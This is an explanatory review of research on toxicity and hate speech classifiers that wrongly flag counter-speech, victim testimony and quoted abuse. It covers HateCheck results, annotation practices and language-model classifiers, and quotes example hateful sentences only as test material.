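# When toxicity classifiers flag counter-speech, victim testimony and quoted abuse

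## What is being misclassified, and why the error is easy to make

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how toxic, abusive or hateful a text is. Websites use these programs to pick out comments for removal or review, social scientists to measure abuse across millions of posts, and developers of language models to clean training data and grade what the models write. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has offered free since 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it and put its peak load at 500 million requests a day. Its last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

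It is well documented that toxicity classifiers often flag people who object to abuse, describe abuse they suffered, or repeat an insult in order to reject it. For example, one person writes "Muslims deserve to die." Another quotes the sentence to condemn it: "Anyone who posts 'Muslims deserve to die' should be ashamed." A Muslim woman reports hearing it: "A man on my bus told me that Muslims deserve to die." A fourth person denies it: "No Muslim deserves to die." All four posts contain nearly the same words about Muslims, but only the first, which simply asserts them, is hateful.

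The denial is a test sentence from *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a collection of functional tests. Each test is a set of short texts with known correct labels that checks one specific ability of a classifier. Three of the four classifiers in the study marked most such denials as hateful.

Counter-speech is a response that opposes hateful or abusive speech. Röttger and colleagues use the term only for direct responses to hate, while *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) also includes replies to misinformation. Victim testimony is a person's account of abuse, harassment or discrimination they suffered. Quoted abuse is abusive language that a writer repeats in order to report, discuss or reject it. One post can be all three, as when a woman publishes an abusive message from a stranger and adds that nobody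 should have to read such things. But "Muslims are our neighbours", posted under a hateful comment, is counter-speech that quotes nothing, and "the guard followed me round the shop again" is testimony that contains no abusive words. Journalists, teachers and courts also quote abuse, often without replying to anyone or describing harm they suffered themselves.

### Use and mention

Part of what separates these sentences is what philosophers of language call the use-mention distinction. People use words to express their meaning, and mention them to talk about the words themselves or about who said them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", and "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Gligorić and colleagues trace the distinction back to the logicians Alfred Tarski, in 1931, and W. V. Quine, in 1940. Two kinds of mention matter most in counter-speech: attributing words to somebody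 else, and commenting on the words themselves, for instance by objecting to a term. Careful writers mark a mention with quotation marks or italics, but people posting online often leave these out, so readers have to work out from the rest of the sentence whose words they are reading.

The distinction between use and mention does not explain every error. The writer of "No Muslim deserves to die" uses these words directly, and a classifier that flags the sentence has missed the negation. A text that only mentions hateful words can also still be harmful. Gligorić and colleagues concede that a writer can hide hostility behind someone else's words, and that people disagree about whether it is acceptable to spell out certain slurs even when discussing them.

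### Hate speech and toxicity

Whether a flag is an error depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. Röttger and colleagues use a definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one, where the protected characteristics include race, religion, disability and sexual orientation. Toxicity is wider and vaguer. Jigsaw defines it as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion.

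"You make me sick", said to one person in a private quarrel, and "You racists make me sick" are therefore both toxic without being hate speech. A hate speech classifier that flags the second remark is wrong, because racists are not a protected group, but flagging it is consistent with a toxicity classifier's definition, whether or not that definition is a good one.

Jigsaw's published wording defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. A victim's account of years of insults is painful to read and may well drive some readers away, but its writer hasn't been rude to anyone, so it should not count as toxic under that definition. Hartmann and colleagues found that the scheme for Perspective's annotators was looser and allowed either condition alone to justify the label. An annotator who followed it correctly could therefore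 label a harrowing account toxic.

### How a classifier is built, and where the error gets in

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) describe in *Ex Machina* how they built an early classifier to find personal attacks among 63 million comments on English Wikipedia's discussion pages. They began by collecting examples, but annotators found attacks in only 0.9 per cent of a random sample of 37,611 comments. The team therefore added 78,126 comments written by users blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of the block. Annotators found attacks in 16.9 per cent of these.

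Most builders of such datasets face the same shortage, and Gligorić and colleagues note that the typical remedy is to search for keywords that tend to accompany abuse. A search for a slur will find many people hurling it and, in most places, far fewer objecting to it. Keyword searches also miss a lot. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study of quarrels about AI on Reddit, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried a keyword rule on 382 posts sampled from the relevant communities, and it kept only 113. Much of the conflict was in titles, memes and allusions, so they dropped the keywords and took every post. Their keywords picked out a topic rather than hate, but a keyword search for hate would probably miss posts for the same reason.

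At least ten paid annotators labelled each Wikipedia comment by answering the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" One of the boxes they could tick read "Being reported or quoted", with the example "Bob said Henri sucks". The form therefore let annotators record a quotation, but only as a kind of attack. Wulczyn and colleagues did not use this detail, and trained their classifier only on whether a comment was labelled as an attack.

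Much of the error comes from the word "contain" in the questions put to annotators. Gligorić and colleagues give a typical question from a later project, whether a text contains "rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful, or unreasonable language", and the literal answer is yes for a post that quotes a slur to condemn it. Not all annotators take the question literally. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on why annotators disagree about toxicity, describes quotations as a gray area: some annotators mark a comment as toxic because it includes toxic text, whatever surrounds that text, and others see a person pushing back. Some also work fast and go by trigger words, so they choose labels they might not choose on a proper reading. Missing context makes this worse, because an annotator who can see that a comment answers an insult may judge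 it quite differently from one who sees the comment alone.

The computer then trains the model, adjusting it until features of the text predict the labels. In *Ex Machina*, the features were short runs of words or characters, with nothing about the author's history or the rest of the thread. If a slur occurs mostly in texts labeled "attack", its letters predict that label very well, and nothing in training pushes the model to give much weight to a "stop saying" in front of it. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes a text harmful. Hartmann and colleagues recount a notorious example from Jigsaw's own early tests, in which Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic because of the identity word. Shortcuts can also be parts of words. The error analysis in *ToxCCIn* (2021) describes classifiers that treated word fragments as toxic,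 apparently because the same fragments occur in "ignorant" and "arrogant".

Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, examined a dataset of 500 comments in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Roman letters, in which placeholders replaced the offensive words. A classifier could label every comment correctly just by checking for a placeholder. They then wrote a test that removes this shortcut by pairing 72 misogynistic uses of a slur with 72 condemnations of the same slur, so that the rule "slur means misogyny" is right exactly half the time. With the slur masked, the best simple classifier left all 72 condemnations unflagged but missed 14 of the misogynistic uses. A frontier language model made no errors. These results fit the view that the slur itself causes much of the over-flagging, though the test sentences come from templates and are probably easier than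 real posts.

Their running example also shows how hard it is to separate use from mention. In it, "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong" counts as harmless and "She was called [slur]" counts as misogynistic. But a witness would say "She was called [slur]", and the woman herself would say "I was called [slur]". A test designed to make this distinction therefore mislabels a report of abuse as misogynistic.

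The trained model gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, whose meaning depends on the training labels. Wulczyn and colleagues got the best results by training on the share of annotators who saw an attack (0.7 if seven out of ten did), so their model's score predicts that share. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's score can't be interpreted as directly, because Jigsaw normalised it on an artificial dataset that was half toxic. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text. If a long post quoted abuse at the start and condemned it after that point, Perspective would score the abuse without the condemnation.

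Acting on a score requires choosing a threshold, the score above which a text is treated as harmful. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless texts. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often chose their threshold ad hoc for each study and did not report it.

Many newer classifiers are language models that receive a definition of toxicity or hate in their instructions, with no special training on labelled posts. The instructions can also state how the model should treat quotation, but this does not remove the problem. Gligorić and colleagues found that the older language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 confused mention with use.

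### Counting the errors

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used a newer kind of classifier, the language model GPT-5.4-mini, and checked it against three researchers' judgements of 766 Reddit posts.

| | Toxic, according to the researchers | Not toxic, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 88 | 32 |
| Not flagged | 24 | 622 |
| Total | 112 | 654 |

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier marks as harmful, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts marked this way. Here it is 32 out of 654, or 4.9 per cent. A false negative is a harmful text that the classifier misses, and the false negative rate here is 24 out of 112, or 21.4 per cent. Readers can easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is much higher here, at 32 out of 120, or over a quarter. Another model in the same comparison, GPT-5-mini,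 caught 98 per cent of the toxic posts, but half of its flags were on posts that the researchers considered harmless.

Three of the 32 false positives were reports of harassment by the other side of the quarrel. To judge how the model treats testimony, we would need the share of all harassment reports that it flagged, which the table doesn't give. Texts that quote or report abuse are rarer than abusive texts, so an overall rate tends to hide these errors. If one harmless text in a hundred quotes abuse, a classifier can flag every text that does so and add at most one percentage point to its false positive rate. This is why tests made up entirely of denunciations, or of testimony, are useful.

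The human labels used to judge a classifier can also be wrong. *ToxCCIn* includes a comment in which only the quoted text is toxic and the writer does not mean it. Annotators had labeled the comment toxic and the classifier had not, so it was counted as a false negative. The paper calls it debatable whether the classifier had made a mistake.

### What happens to the score

A platform can remove a post that scores above the threshold or send it to a human moderator. Developers of language models may also run the classifier over text they have collected for training and drop whatever it flags, as Hartmann and colleagues say Google and DeepMind have reported doing. Any condemnation of hate that the classifier mistakes for hate is then missing from the training data. If the developers evaluate the finished model with the same classifier, the results will not show the loss.

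A score can also be used during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model to change how it behaves. In one common form, a program scores the model's answers, and training makes answers with high scores more likely. This score is called the reward signal. If it comes from a toxicity classifier, with low toxicity given a high reward, an answer that denounces hate will get too low a reward whenever the classifier mistakes it for hate. The model will then probably write fewer such answers, but only measuring it after training can confirm this. Other developers use a preference reward model, trained on comparisons between answers to predict which answer people would prefer. This model need not contain any definition of toxicity, but it can still score an explanation of why a remark is hateful lower than an evasive reply.

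## HateCheck: tests that put denunciations of hate to classifiers

HateCheck consists of 3,728 short English texts, mostly single sentences. Röttger and colleagues wrote them in late 2020 to identify the kinds of text that hate speech classifiers get wrong. Researchers usually evaluate a classifier by training it on part of a labelled dataset and measuring how well it does on the rest. But the test posts come from the same keyword searches and the same annotators as the training posts, so a classifier that relies on a shortcut can do well on both. Röttger and colleagues instead used functional tests, an idea from software engineering.

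### From interviews to test sentences

The team first interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American non-governmental organisations about what moderation systems get wrong. Most of the organisations monitor online hate and report it to platforms. Few of the interviewees had a technical background, but most had been targets of online hate. The concern they mentioned most often was counter-speech that quotes hate. One described people who quote someone to call that person out, only for the system to flag their own posts. Interviews can't establish how often this happens, but they show that the counter-speech tests address a complaint about real platforms.

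The team used the interviews and earlier research to list 59 abilities that a hate speech classifier should have, then cut the list to 29. They dropped abilities that a single English text could not test, such as judging a reply in the light of the comment above it. They also dropped abilities where people disagree about the right answer, which ruled out humour.

Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hateful sentences, including threats, slurs and hate with altered spelling. The other eleven contain harmless sentences, each of which the team wrote by changing a hateful one as little as possible. For example, "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants". A classifier that relies only on the words the two sentences share will get one of them wrong.

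Most of the sentences come from templates such as "I hate [group]", filled in with one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Other templates have a slot for a slur. The 460 templates produced 3,495 sentences, and the team wrote another 406 one by one.

Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, five to a sentence. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 3,879 of the 3,901 sentences. The team threw out the other 22. It also removed every other sentence made from the same templates, so that no group would have fewer sentences than the rest. This left 2,563 hateful and 1,165 harmless sentences. When a classifier disagrees with one of these labels, the classifier is almost certainly wrong, whereas labels on real posts are often debatable, as with the quoted comment in *ToxCCIn*.

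### Quoting, referring and denying

Three of the harmless tests concern people who oppose hate. The first, which Röttger and colleagues number F20, has 173 sentences that denounce hate by quoting it in full, such as "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful."

F21 has 141 sentences that denounce hate by referring to it, such as "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting." These are harder to classify in one way, because no quotation marks separate the insult from the writer's own words. In this example, a reader has to notice "stop calling" to see whose opinion "disgusting" is.

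F15 has 133 sentences that negate a hateful statement, including "No Muslim deserves to die" and its counterparts for the other groups. Röttger and colleagues do not class these as counter-speech, because the sentences don't respond to anything, but people do say such things against hate.

Many of the test sentences differ only in the group or slur they mention. An average template yields between seven and eight sentences, so the 173 quoting sentences probably come from about twenty templates. A classifier that fails on one version of a template will often fail on the others, so differences of a few percentage points between classifiers mean little on these tests.

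### How four classifiers did

Röttger and colleagues tested two classifiers of their own and two commercial ones. They built their own by fine-tuning BERT, an early language model that researchers often adapt for classification. They trained one on about 25,000 tweets collected by Thomas Davidson and colleagues, and the other on about 100,000 collected by Antigoni Founta and colleagues. Only 5 or 6 per cent of the tweets in each collection were hateful, so the team gave errors on hateful tweets more weight in training. This helps a classifier find rare hate, but probably also makes it more likely to flag harmless posts.

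HateCheck tested two commercial classifiers, Perspective in December 2020 and Two Hat's SiftNinja a month later. For Perspective, it used the "identity attack" score with a threshold of 50 per cent. Jigsaw describes this score as a measure of negative or hateful comments that target someone for their identity, so flagging a denunciation of hate is an error by Perspective's own definition. It is less clear that such a flag would be an error for Perspective's broader toxicity score.

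The table gives the percentage of sentences that each classifier labelled correctly.

| | BERT (Davidson tweets) | BERT (Founta tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences (2,563) | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless sentences (1,165) | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| F20: denounces hate by quoting it (173) | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| F21: denounces hate by referring to it (141) | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
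| F15: negates a hateful statement (133) | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |

Perspective was the best of the four classifiers overall but the worst on all three of these tests. It flagged 146 of the 173 denunciations that quoted hate and 128 of the 133 negated hateful statements.

SiftNinja's far better figures mean little because it missed 91 per cent of the hateful sentences. A program that never flagged anything would get 100 per cent on all three tests. SiftNinja was also more than twice as likely to flag a denunciation that quotes hate (20 per cent) as a hateful sentence (9 per cent). It was probably reacting to slurs. It caught half of the sentences in the main test of hateful slurs and less than a quarter in every other hateful test, and it flagged four out of five sentences in which people use a reclaimed slur about themselves.

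The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets flagged 75.5 per cent of the hateful sentences and 73.4 per cent of the denunciations that quote hate. The model trained on the Founta tweets flagged 65.5 and 67.1 per cent, so neither model distinguished between the two kinds of sentence in this test.

The errors have more than one cause. The first BERT model flagged 79 per cent of neutral statements such as "I live with two Muslims", so naming a group was usually enough to get a statement flagged. Perspective passed 84 per cent of the neutral statements, which suggests that Jigsaw had made progress on its early problem with identity words. But Perspective still flagged nearly half of positive statements such as "I love Muslims". Its almost complete failure on negations must therefore owe much to the hateful phrase itself, with "deserves to die" far outweighing the "no" at the start of the sentence.

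Yet Perspective and the BERT models could take account of context in some cases. All three labelled at least 98 per cent of sentences with harmless swearing as non-hateful, and also caught most of the hateful sentences that contained swear words. A plausible explanation is that people often swear harmlessly on social media, so the training data contained many examples of it but few denunciations of hate. Röttger and colleagues note that tests of this kind can't distinguish gaps in the training data from a deeper inability of the model, but also that their two BERT models gave different results despite differing only in their training data.

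### A worked example

Suppose a website receives 1,000 hateful posts and 1,000 posts that quote hate to denounce it, and Perspective flags them at the same rates as the HateCheck sentences, 89.5 per cent and 84.4 per cent. It would flag 895 hateful posts and 844 denunciations, so 51.5 per cent of the 1,739 flagged posts would be hateful. A moderator picking posts at random would find hate 50 per cent of the time, so the classifier is almost useless for separating these two kinds of post.

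Real websites don't receive hate and denunciations of it in equal numbers. If a website received 1,000 hateful posts and only 20 denunciations, Perspective would flag about 17 of the denunciations, but 98 per cent of its flags on these two kinds of post would be correct. The website's owner might be very pleased with the classifier even though it flagged most of the posts that quoted hate to denounce it.

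The rates would also change. The 84.4 per cent comes from some twenty sentence patterns that the team wrote to be difficult. HateCheck sentences average about nine words, so the quoted abuse takes up much of the text. Longer posts give the writer more room to object, which may help a classifier, but real writers are sometimes sarcastic or leave out quotation marks, which may hurt it. The true rate could be well below 84.4 per cent, or above it.

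The 89.5 per cent is no better a guide, because it depends on the mix of hateful sentences in HateCheck. For instance, about 30 per cent of them have altered spelling, such as missing letters or spaces between letters, and nobody chose that share to match what people post. Both rates also apply only at a threshold of 50 per cent.

### What the tests leave out

None of the 29 tests covers victim testimony. The closest are F20 and F21, but in both the writer explicitly says that the hateful words are hurtful or have to stop. Someone who writes "A man on my bus told me that Muslims deserve to die" often adds no such comment, because the judgement is obvious. A classifier could do very well on both tests by recognising phrases like "deeply hurtful" and still flag all testimony that lacks such a comment.

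HateCheck also presents every sentence alone, although much counter-speech makes sense only as a reply. Röttger and colleagues note further that the suite has no images, covers seven groups and a limited number of slurs, and does not change as language changes. It also treats each group separately, although one interviewee, a black woman, said that the abuse she receives is about her race and her sex at once.

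A classifier that fails F20 therefore has a definite weakness, but one that passes has only shown that it can handle those particular sentences. Röttger and colleagues say they would consider it a misuse of HateCheck to make broad claims for a classifier because it did well. This caution doesn't weaken their main finding that widely used classifiers failed on very simple sentences.

### Training on the test sentences

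If classifiers fail on denunciations because their training data contains too few of them, the natural remedy is to add more. Röttger and colleagues suggested this for negated hate and counter-speech, but warned that the added sentences could introduce their own biases.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, tried the most direct version of the remedy and trained on HateCheck itself. They took BERT classifiers already trained on the Davidson or the Founta tweets, trained them further on part of HateCheck and tested them on the rest. In one experiment they chose the test sentences at random. In others they held back every sentence about one group, or one complete test, or a whole family of related tests. HateCheck has 11 such families, and F20 and F21 make up the counter-speech family.

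Accuracy rose sharply on the sentences held back at random, as expected, since the same template could supply sentences for both training and testing. It also rose for groups left out of the classifier's HateCheck training and, by a smaller amount, for complete tests left out of it. But when the researchers held back a whole family of tests, accuracy fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

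This suggests that training on counter-speech that quotes hate would help with counter-speech that refers to it, because both belong to the same family. Training on the other ten families would probably not help with either, although Luz de Araujo and Roth pooled their results over all the families, so counter-speech could be an exception. Training on HateCheck is unlikely to help with victim testimony, since it contains none.

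The further training also made the classifiers worse at recognising hate in ordinary tweets, in both collections. One tweet in the Davidson collection is a request for a scholarship, written with a space between every letter. The classifier gave it a 98 per cent probability of being harmless before the further training and 1 per cent afterwards. In HateCheck, only hateful sentences have letters spaced out like this, so the classifier had learned to treat the spacing itself as a sign of hate.

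The reverse could happen with quotation. HateCheck quotes hate only in sentences that denounce it, so a classifier trained on them might learn to treat anything after an opening like "Statements like" as harmless. Anyone who noticed could then use the phrase to get real abuse past the classifier. A better training set would mix denunciations, hostile quotations and ordinary posts. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained on tweets first and HateCheck second, so their study does not show how much of the damage such mixing would prevent.

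### Ten more languages

The 2020 results are too old to describe current technology, but several teams have since repeated the tests. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), commissioned by Jigsaw, extended them to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native speakers wrote 36,582 test cases based on the English ones, adapting them where a literal translation would have sounded odd.

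The team then tested a multilingual model that they had fine-tuned on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. The share of denunciations quoting hate that it correctly labelled as non-hateful ranged from 10 per cent in Arabic to 61 per cent in Polish. For denunciations that refer to hate, its accuracy ranged from 10 per cent in Arabic to 65 per cent in Spanish, and for negated hate, from 10 per cent in Hindi to 44 per cent in Mandarin.

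The best of these figures need the same caution as SiftNinja's, because in Polish and Spanish the model flagged relatively little overall. It caught only 51 and 43 per cent, respectively, of hateful sentences with slurs. The comparison between languages is also rough, because the sentences are not exact translations. Perspective offered its identity attack score in three of the ten languages (German, Italian and Portuguese) and did worse than the team's own model in all three.

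A separate Hindi suite, *HateCheckHIn* (2022), took 28 of its 34 tests from HateCheck and added six that involve more than one language. All the models in the study did very poorly on those six. This matters for counter-speech where people switch languages within a post, though the result is about mixed language in general.

### Language models as classifiers

Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, ran the English and multilingual tests on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They gave it a definition of hate speech very close to HateCheck's and asked for a yes or no on each sentence. In English it caught at least 97 per cent of the sentences in every hateful test. It also passed 91 per cent of the negated sentences, compared with 4 per cent for Perspective. But it flagged 59 per cent of the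 denunciations that quote hate and 40 per cent of those that refer to it.

It did worse on denunciations in other languages. It passed only 1 per cent of the tests where a denunciation quotes hate in Arabic, 8 per cent in Hindi, and between 17 and 31 per cent in the other eight languages. Das and colleagues call such errors unacceptable because they penalise people trying to counter hate.

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports HateCheck error rates, averaged over different definitions of hate speech, for Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5, three openly available language models with no special training for the task. Each model erred most often on the test in which people denounce hate by quoting it. The next table compares these results with the earlier English ones, as percentages of harmless sentences that the model correctly passed.

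| Model | Quotes hate to denounce it | Refers to hate to denounce it | Negates hate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, December 2020 | 16 | 18 | 4 | Röttger and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 41 | 60 | 91 | Das and colleagues |
| Llama-3 | 6 | 20 | 63 | *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* |
| Mistral | 23 | 58 | at least 76 | *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* |
| Flan-T5 | 15 | 31 | 78 | *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* |

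The language models handled negation far better than Perspective had, but they improved much less on quotation, where Llama-3 did worse than Perspective. A model that can understand "No Muslim deserves to die" should also be able to understand "Statements like 'Muslims are scum' are deeply hurtful", so comprehension is evidently not the only difficulty. The models may have treated a complete hateful statement as decisive, whoever was making it. Llama-3 also had a strong general tendency to flag sentences, and missed fewer than 8 per cent of them in each hateful test.

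All of these models are old by now, but researchers still use HateCheck on current ones. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), for example, applies HateCheck's 3,728 cases to four recent models, DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, and asks each for a label, a confidence score and a reason. It mainly tests whether a model's judgements and reasons stay consistent when the group named in a sentence changes, rather than how the model treats counter-speech.

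Current models may do better, since a frontier model made no errors on the condemnations in the Hinglish study. But a high score on HateCheck would be harder to interpret now than in 2020, because the sentences and their labels have been public for years and a new model may have been trained on them. A new set of denunciations, using unpublished sentence patterns, would be a more convincing test.

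### Commercial moderation services

Many websites buy moderation as a service without seeing the model behind it. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five such services between March and August 2024: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. They sent about five million queries drawn from four existing datasets. These did not include HateCheck, so the results don't directly update its figures.

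Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless texts in one dataset and 42.3 per cent in another, and Google's false positive rates ranged from 39 to 77 per cent. A service's error rate therefore means little without a description of the texts it was measured on. This is another reason to be wary of applying HateCheck's percentages to a real website.

To find out what caused the errors, two of the researchers read a sample of 928 false positives from two of the datasets. They also estimated how much each word contributed to a score, and found that words for groups, such as "gay" and "jews", were often among the largest contributors. The services had apparently flagged some neutral sentences only for naming a group. These sentences made up 27 per cent of Microsoft's sampled errors but 6 per cent of Perspective's, which fits Perspective's good result on HateCheck's neutral statements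 four years earlier.

Counter-speech accounted for between 6 and 9 per cent of the sampled false positives, depending on the service. Like the figure for harassment reports in the Reddit study, this is a share of the mistakes, not an error rate, so it depends heavily on how much counter-speech the datasets contained. Nine per cent of the errors would be a very poor result if counter-speech made up only 1 per cent of the harmless texts, but a rather good one if it made up 20 per cent. The researchers read only texts that the services had got wrong, so they had no count of the counter-speech that the services correctly classified as harmless.

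Hartmann and colleagues conclude that all five services flag too much counter-speech. The sample shows that each service made such errors as recently as 2024, on texts that nobody had designed to test counter-speech, but it can't show whether the services were worse at counter-speech than at other harmless texts. The two readers thought that 2 to 13 per cent of the supposed false positives, depending on the service, were hateful after all, and they were unsure about a further 9 to 17 per cent.

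### Perspective's last weeks

Perspective is still running as of early December 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for new access or larger quotas in February, ahead of the shutdown, and is offering no help with moving to another service.

The version now running is probably not the one that Röttger and colleagues tested. Hartmann and colleagues explain in their 2026 review that Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions or publishing a change log. They cite an experiment in which Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a large set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, roughly halving the number of toxic prompts. The 84.4 per cent error rate on denunciations that quote hate dates from December 2020, and today's rate could be much lower.

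Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets through Perspective, including all of HateCheck, and released the scores. They don't report Perspective's accuracy on HateCheck, but anyone can calculate it at any threshold by matching the scores to the original sentences. After 31 December, nobody will be able to run new sentences through Perspective, so researchers who want to know how it treats a new set of victim testimony have less than a month left to test it.

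Websites that relied on Perspective have several replacements, each with its own difficulties. The developers of Detoxify, a popular open classifier trained on data Jigsaw published, warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, but OpenAI can likewise change the underlying model without changing its name.

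Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open models built for moderation, take a written policy along with the text, so a website could write one that allows quoting hate to condemn it. The website would still need to test whether the models follow the policy. GPT-3.5 was given a definition of hate speech that did not cover denunciations, but it still flagged most denunciations that quoted hate.

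## Counter-speech written by people, judged by language models

HateCheck's sentences are short, blunt and written to expose errors. Gligorić and colleagues tested classifiers on replies that people had written to particular hateful or false statements, which are closer to ordinary counter-speech. They also investigated whether classifiers flag such replies because of treating mention as use, and whether explaining the distinction to a language model helps.

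### The replies and the two tasks

The texts came from existing collections that pair harmful statements with replies. For hate speech, the team chose replies written by human experts. In one pair, the reply to "Jews are born greedy" traces this charge to medieval stereotypes and says it has nothing to do with how Jews handle money. For misinformation, the statements are false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, taken from social media. Social media users wrote some of the replies and recruited participants wrote the rest.

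Most replies repeat a little of the statement they answer. The longest run of words shared by a reply and its statement averages 3.4 words. Two annotators checked a sample of 160 texts and found that every statement used the harmful language and every reply mentioned it.

The published percentages are consistent with a set of 90 replies to hate and 823 replies to misinformation. One misclassified reply to hate therefore raises the error rate by more than one percentage point, and the margins of error are wide.

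In the first task, three OpenAI models classified texts as either using or mentioning harmful language, with both terms explained in the prompt. GPT-4 misclassified mention as use in 20.0 per cent of the replies to hate, and GPT-3.5-turbo in only 6.8 per cent. But GPT-3.5-turbo also labelled texts as "mention" more often in general, including 20.0 per cent of the hateful statements and half of the false claims about vaccines, compared with about 4 per cent of each for GPT-4.

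In the second task, the models classified texts as hateful or not, or as misinformation or not. The prompt defined hateful content but did not mention quotation or counter-speech. For hate, the team also tested Perspective and two classifiers built on early language models. These were ToxiGen HateBERT, named after the ToxiGen dataset of machine-written hate, and a version of RoBERTa. GPT-3.5-instruct is an older variant of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had not trained on human feedback. The table shows each classifier's error rate.

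| | Replies wrongly flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4 ± 10.0 | 77.8 ± 7.2 |
| Perspective, identity attack | 21.1 ± 7.5 | 33.3 ± 9.7 |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20.0 ± 7.5 | 36.7 ± 9.2 |
| Perspective, insult | 4.4 ± 3.9 | 61.1 ± 9.9 |
| RoBERTa | 17.8 ± 7.5 | 26.7 ± 8.7 |
| GPT-3.5-instruct | 25.6 ± 8.6 | 13.3 ± 7.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.1 ± 6.1 | 22.2 ± 8.1 |
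| GPT-4 | 8.9 ± 5.0 | 20.0 ± 7.5 |

GPT-4 did best overall. It flagged eight of the 90 replies (8.9 per cent) and GPT-3.5-turbo flagged ten (11.1 per cent), but a gap of two replies is no evidence that one model is better. GPT-4's lead over Perspective's identity attack score, which flagged 19 replies, is more convincing. ToxiGen HateBERT was useless on these texts because it flagged slightly more of the replies (24.4 per cent) than of the hateful statements (22.2 per cent).

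The models made similar errors with misinformation. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10.2 per cent of the replies as misinformation, and GPT-3.5-turbo flagged 22.1 per cent. A RoBERTa classifier trained to detect fake news flagged 97.9 per cent.

### Why Perspective did better than on HateCheck

Perspective's identity attack score flagged about a fifth of these replies, but 84 per cent of the HateCheck sentences that quote hate to denounce it. Jigsaw retrained Perspective between the two studies, which may account for part of the difference. Retraining can't account for all of it, because GPT-3.5 also wrongly flagged only 11 per cent of the replies here, compared with 59 per cent of those HateCheck sentences in the study by Das and colleagues. The replies must therefore be easier to classify than the HateCheck sentences.

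One reason is that the replies contain less hate for their length. HateCheck's "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful" has eight words, and three of them form a complete hateful sentence. The reply about Jews and greed has 23 words, four of them from the hateful statement. Only seven of the 90 replies to hate contain quotation marks.

The hate that the replies answer is also milder than HateCheck's. Perspective caught two thirds of the hateful statements in this study, compared with nearly 90 per cent of those in HateCheck. Repeating "born greedy" probably adds less to a score than repeating a slur or a death threat. The share of hateful statements that Perspective flagged was 46 percentage points higher than the share of replies in this study, but in HateCheck the gap between hateful sentences and denunciations that quote them was only five points.

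Tone may matter too. Experts tend to explain calmly why a claim is wrong, whereas many HateCheck sentences are rebukes. A classifier trained to detect rudeness may well score a calm explanation lower. But politeness did not seem to help the language models with misinformation, and GPT-4 apparently recognised disagreement more easily when the writer was blunt. When Gligorić and colleagues compared the wording of GPT-4's correct and incorrect classifications, "please" was one of the words most typical of the replies it wrongly flagged, along with "vaccine", "gene" and "mRNA". "Fake", "lying" and "misleading" were typical of those it correctly passed.

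Neither set of texts is a good sample of what people post. Ordinary users are angrier than these experts, make more spelling mistakes and often leave out the explanation. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested classifiers on real tweets in several languages and found that they mistook quoted or mentioned hate for hate speech there too. But the most common cause of false positives was swearing and aggression that did not target a protected group. Such posts made up 38 per cent of the tweets that the models rated most likely to be hateful.

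### Does one mistake cause the other?

Gligorić and colleagues argue that models flag counter-speech because they mistake mention for use. To test this, they looked at the second task and compared how often each model flagged replies misread as use in the first task with how often it flagged those read correctly. With hate and misinformation combined, GPT-4 flagged 15.8 per cent of the misread replies and 4.5 per cent of the others. A difference this large is extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

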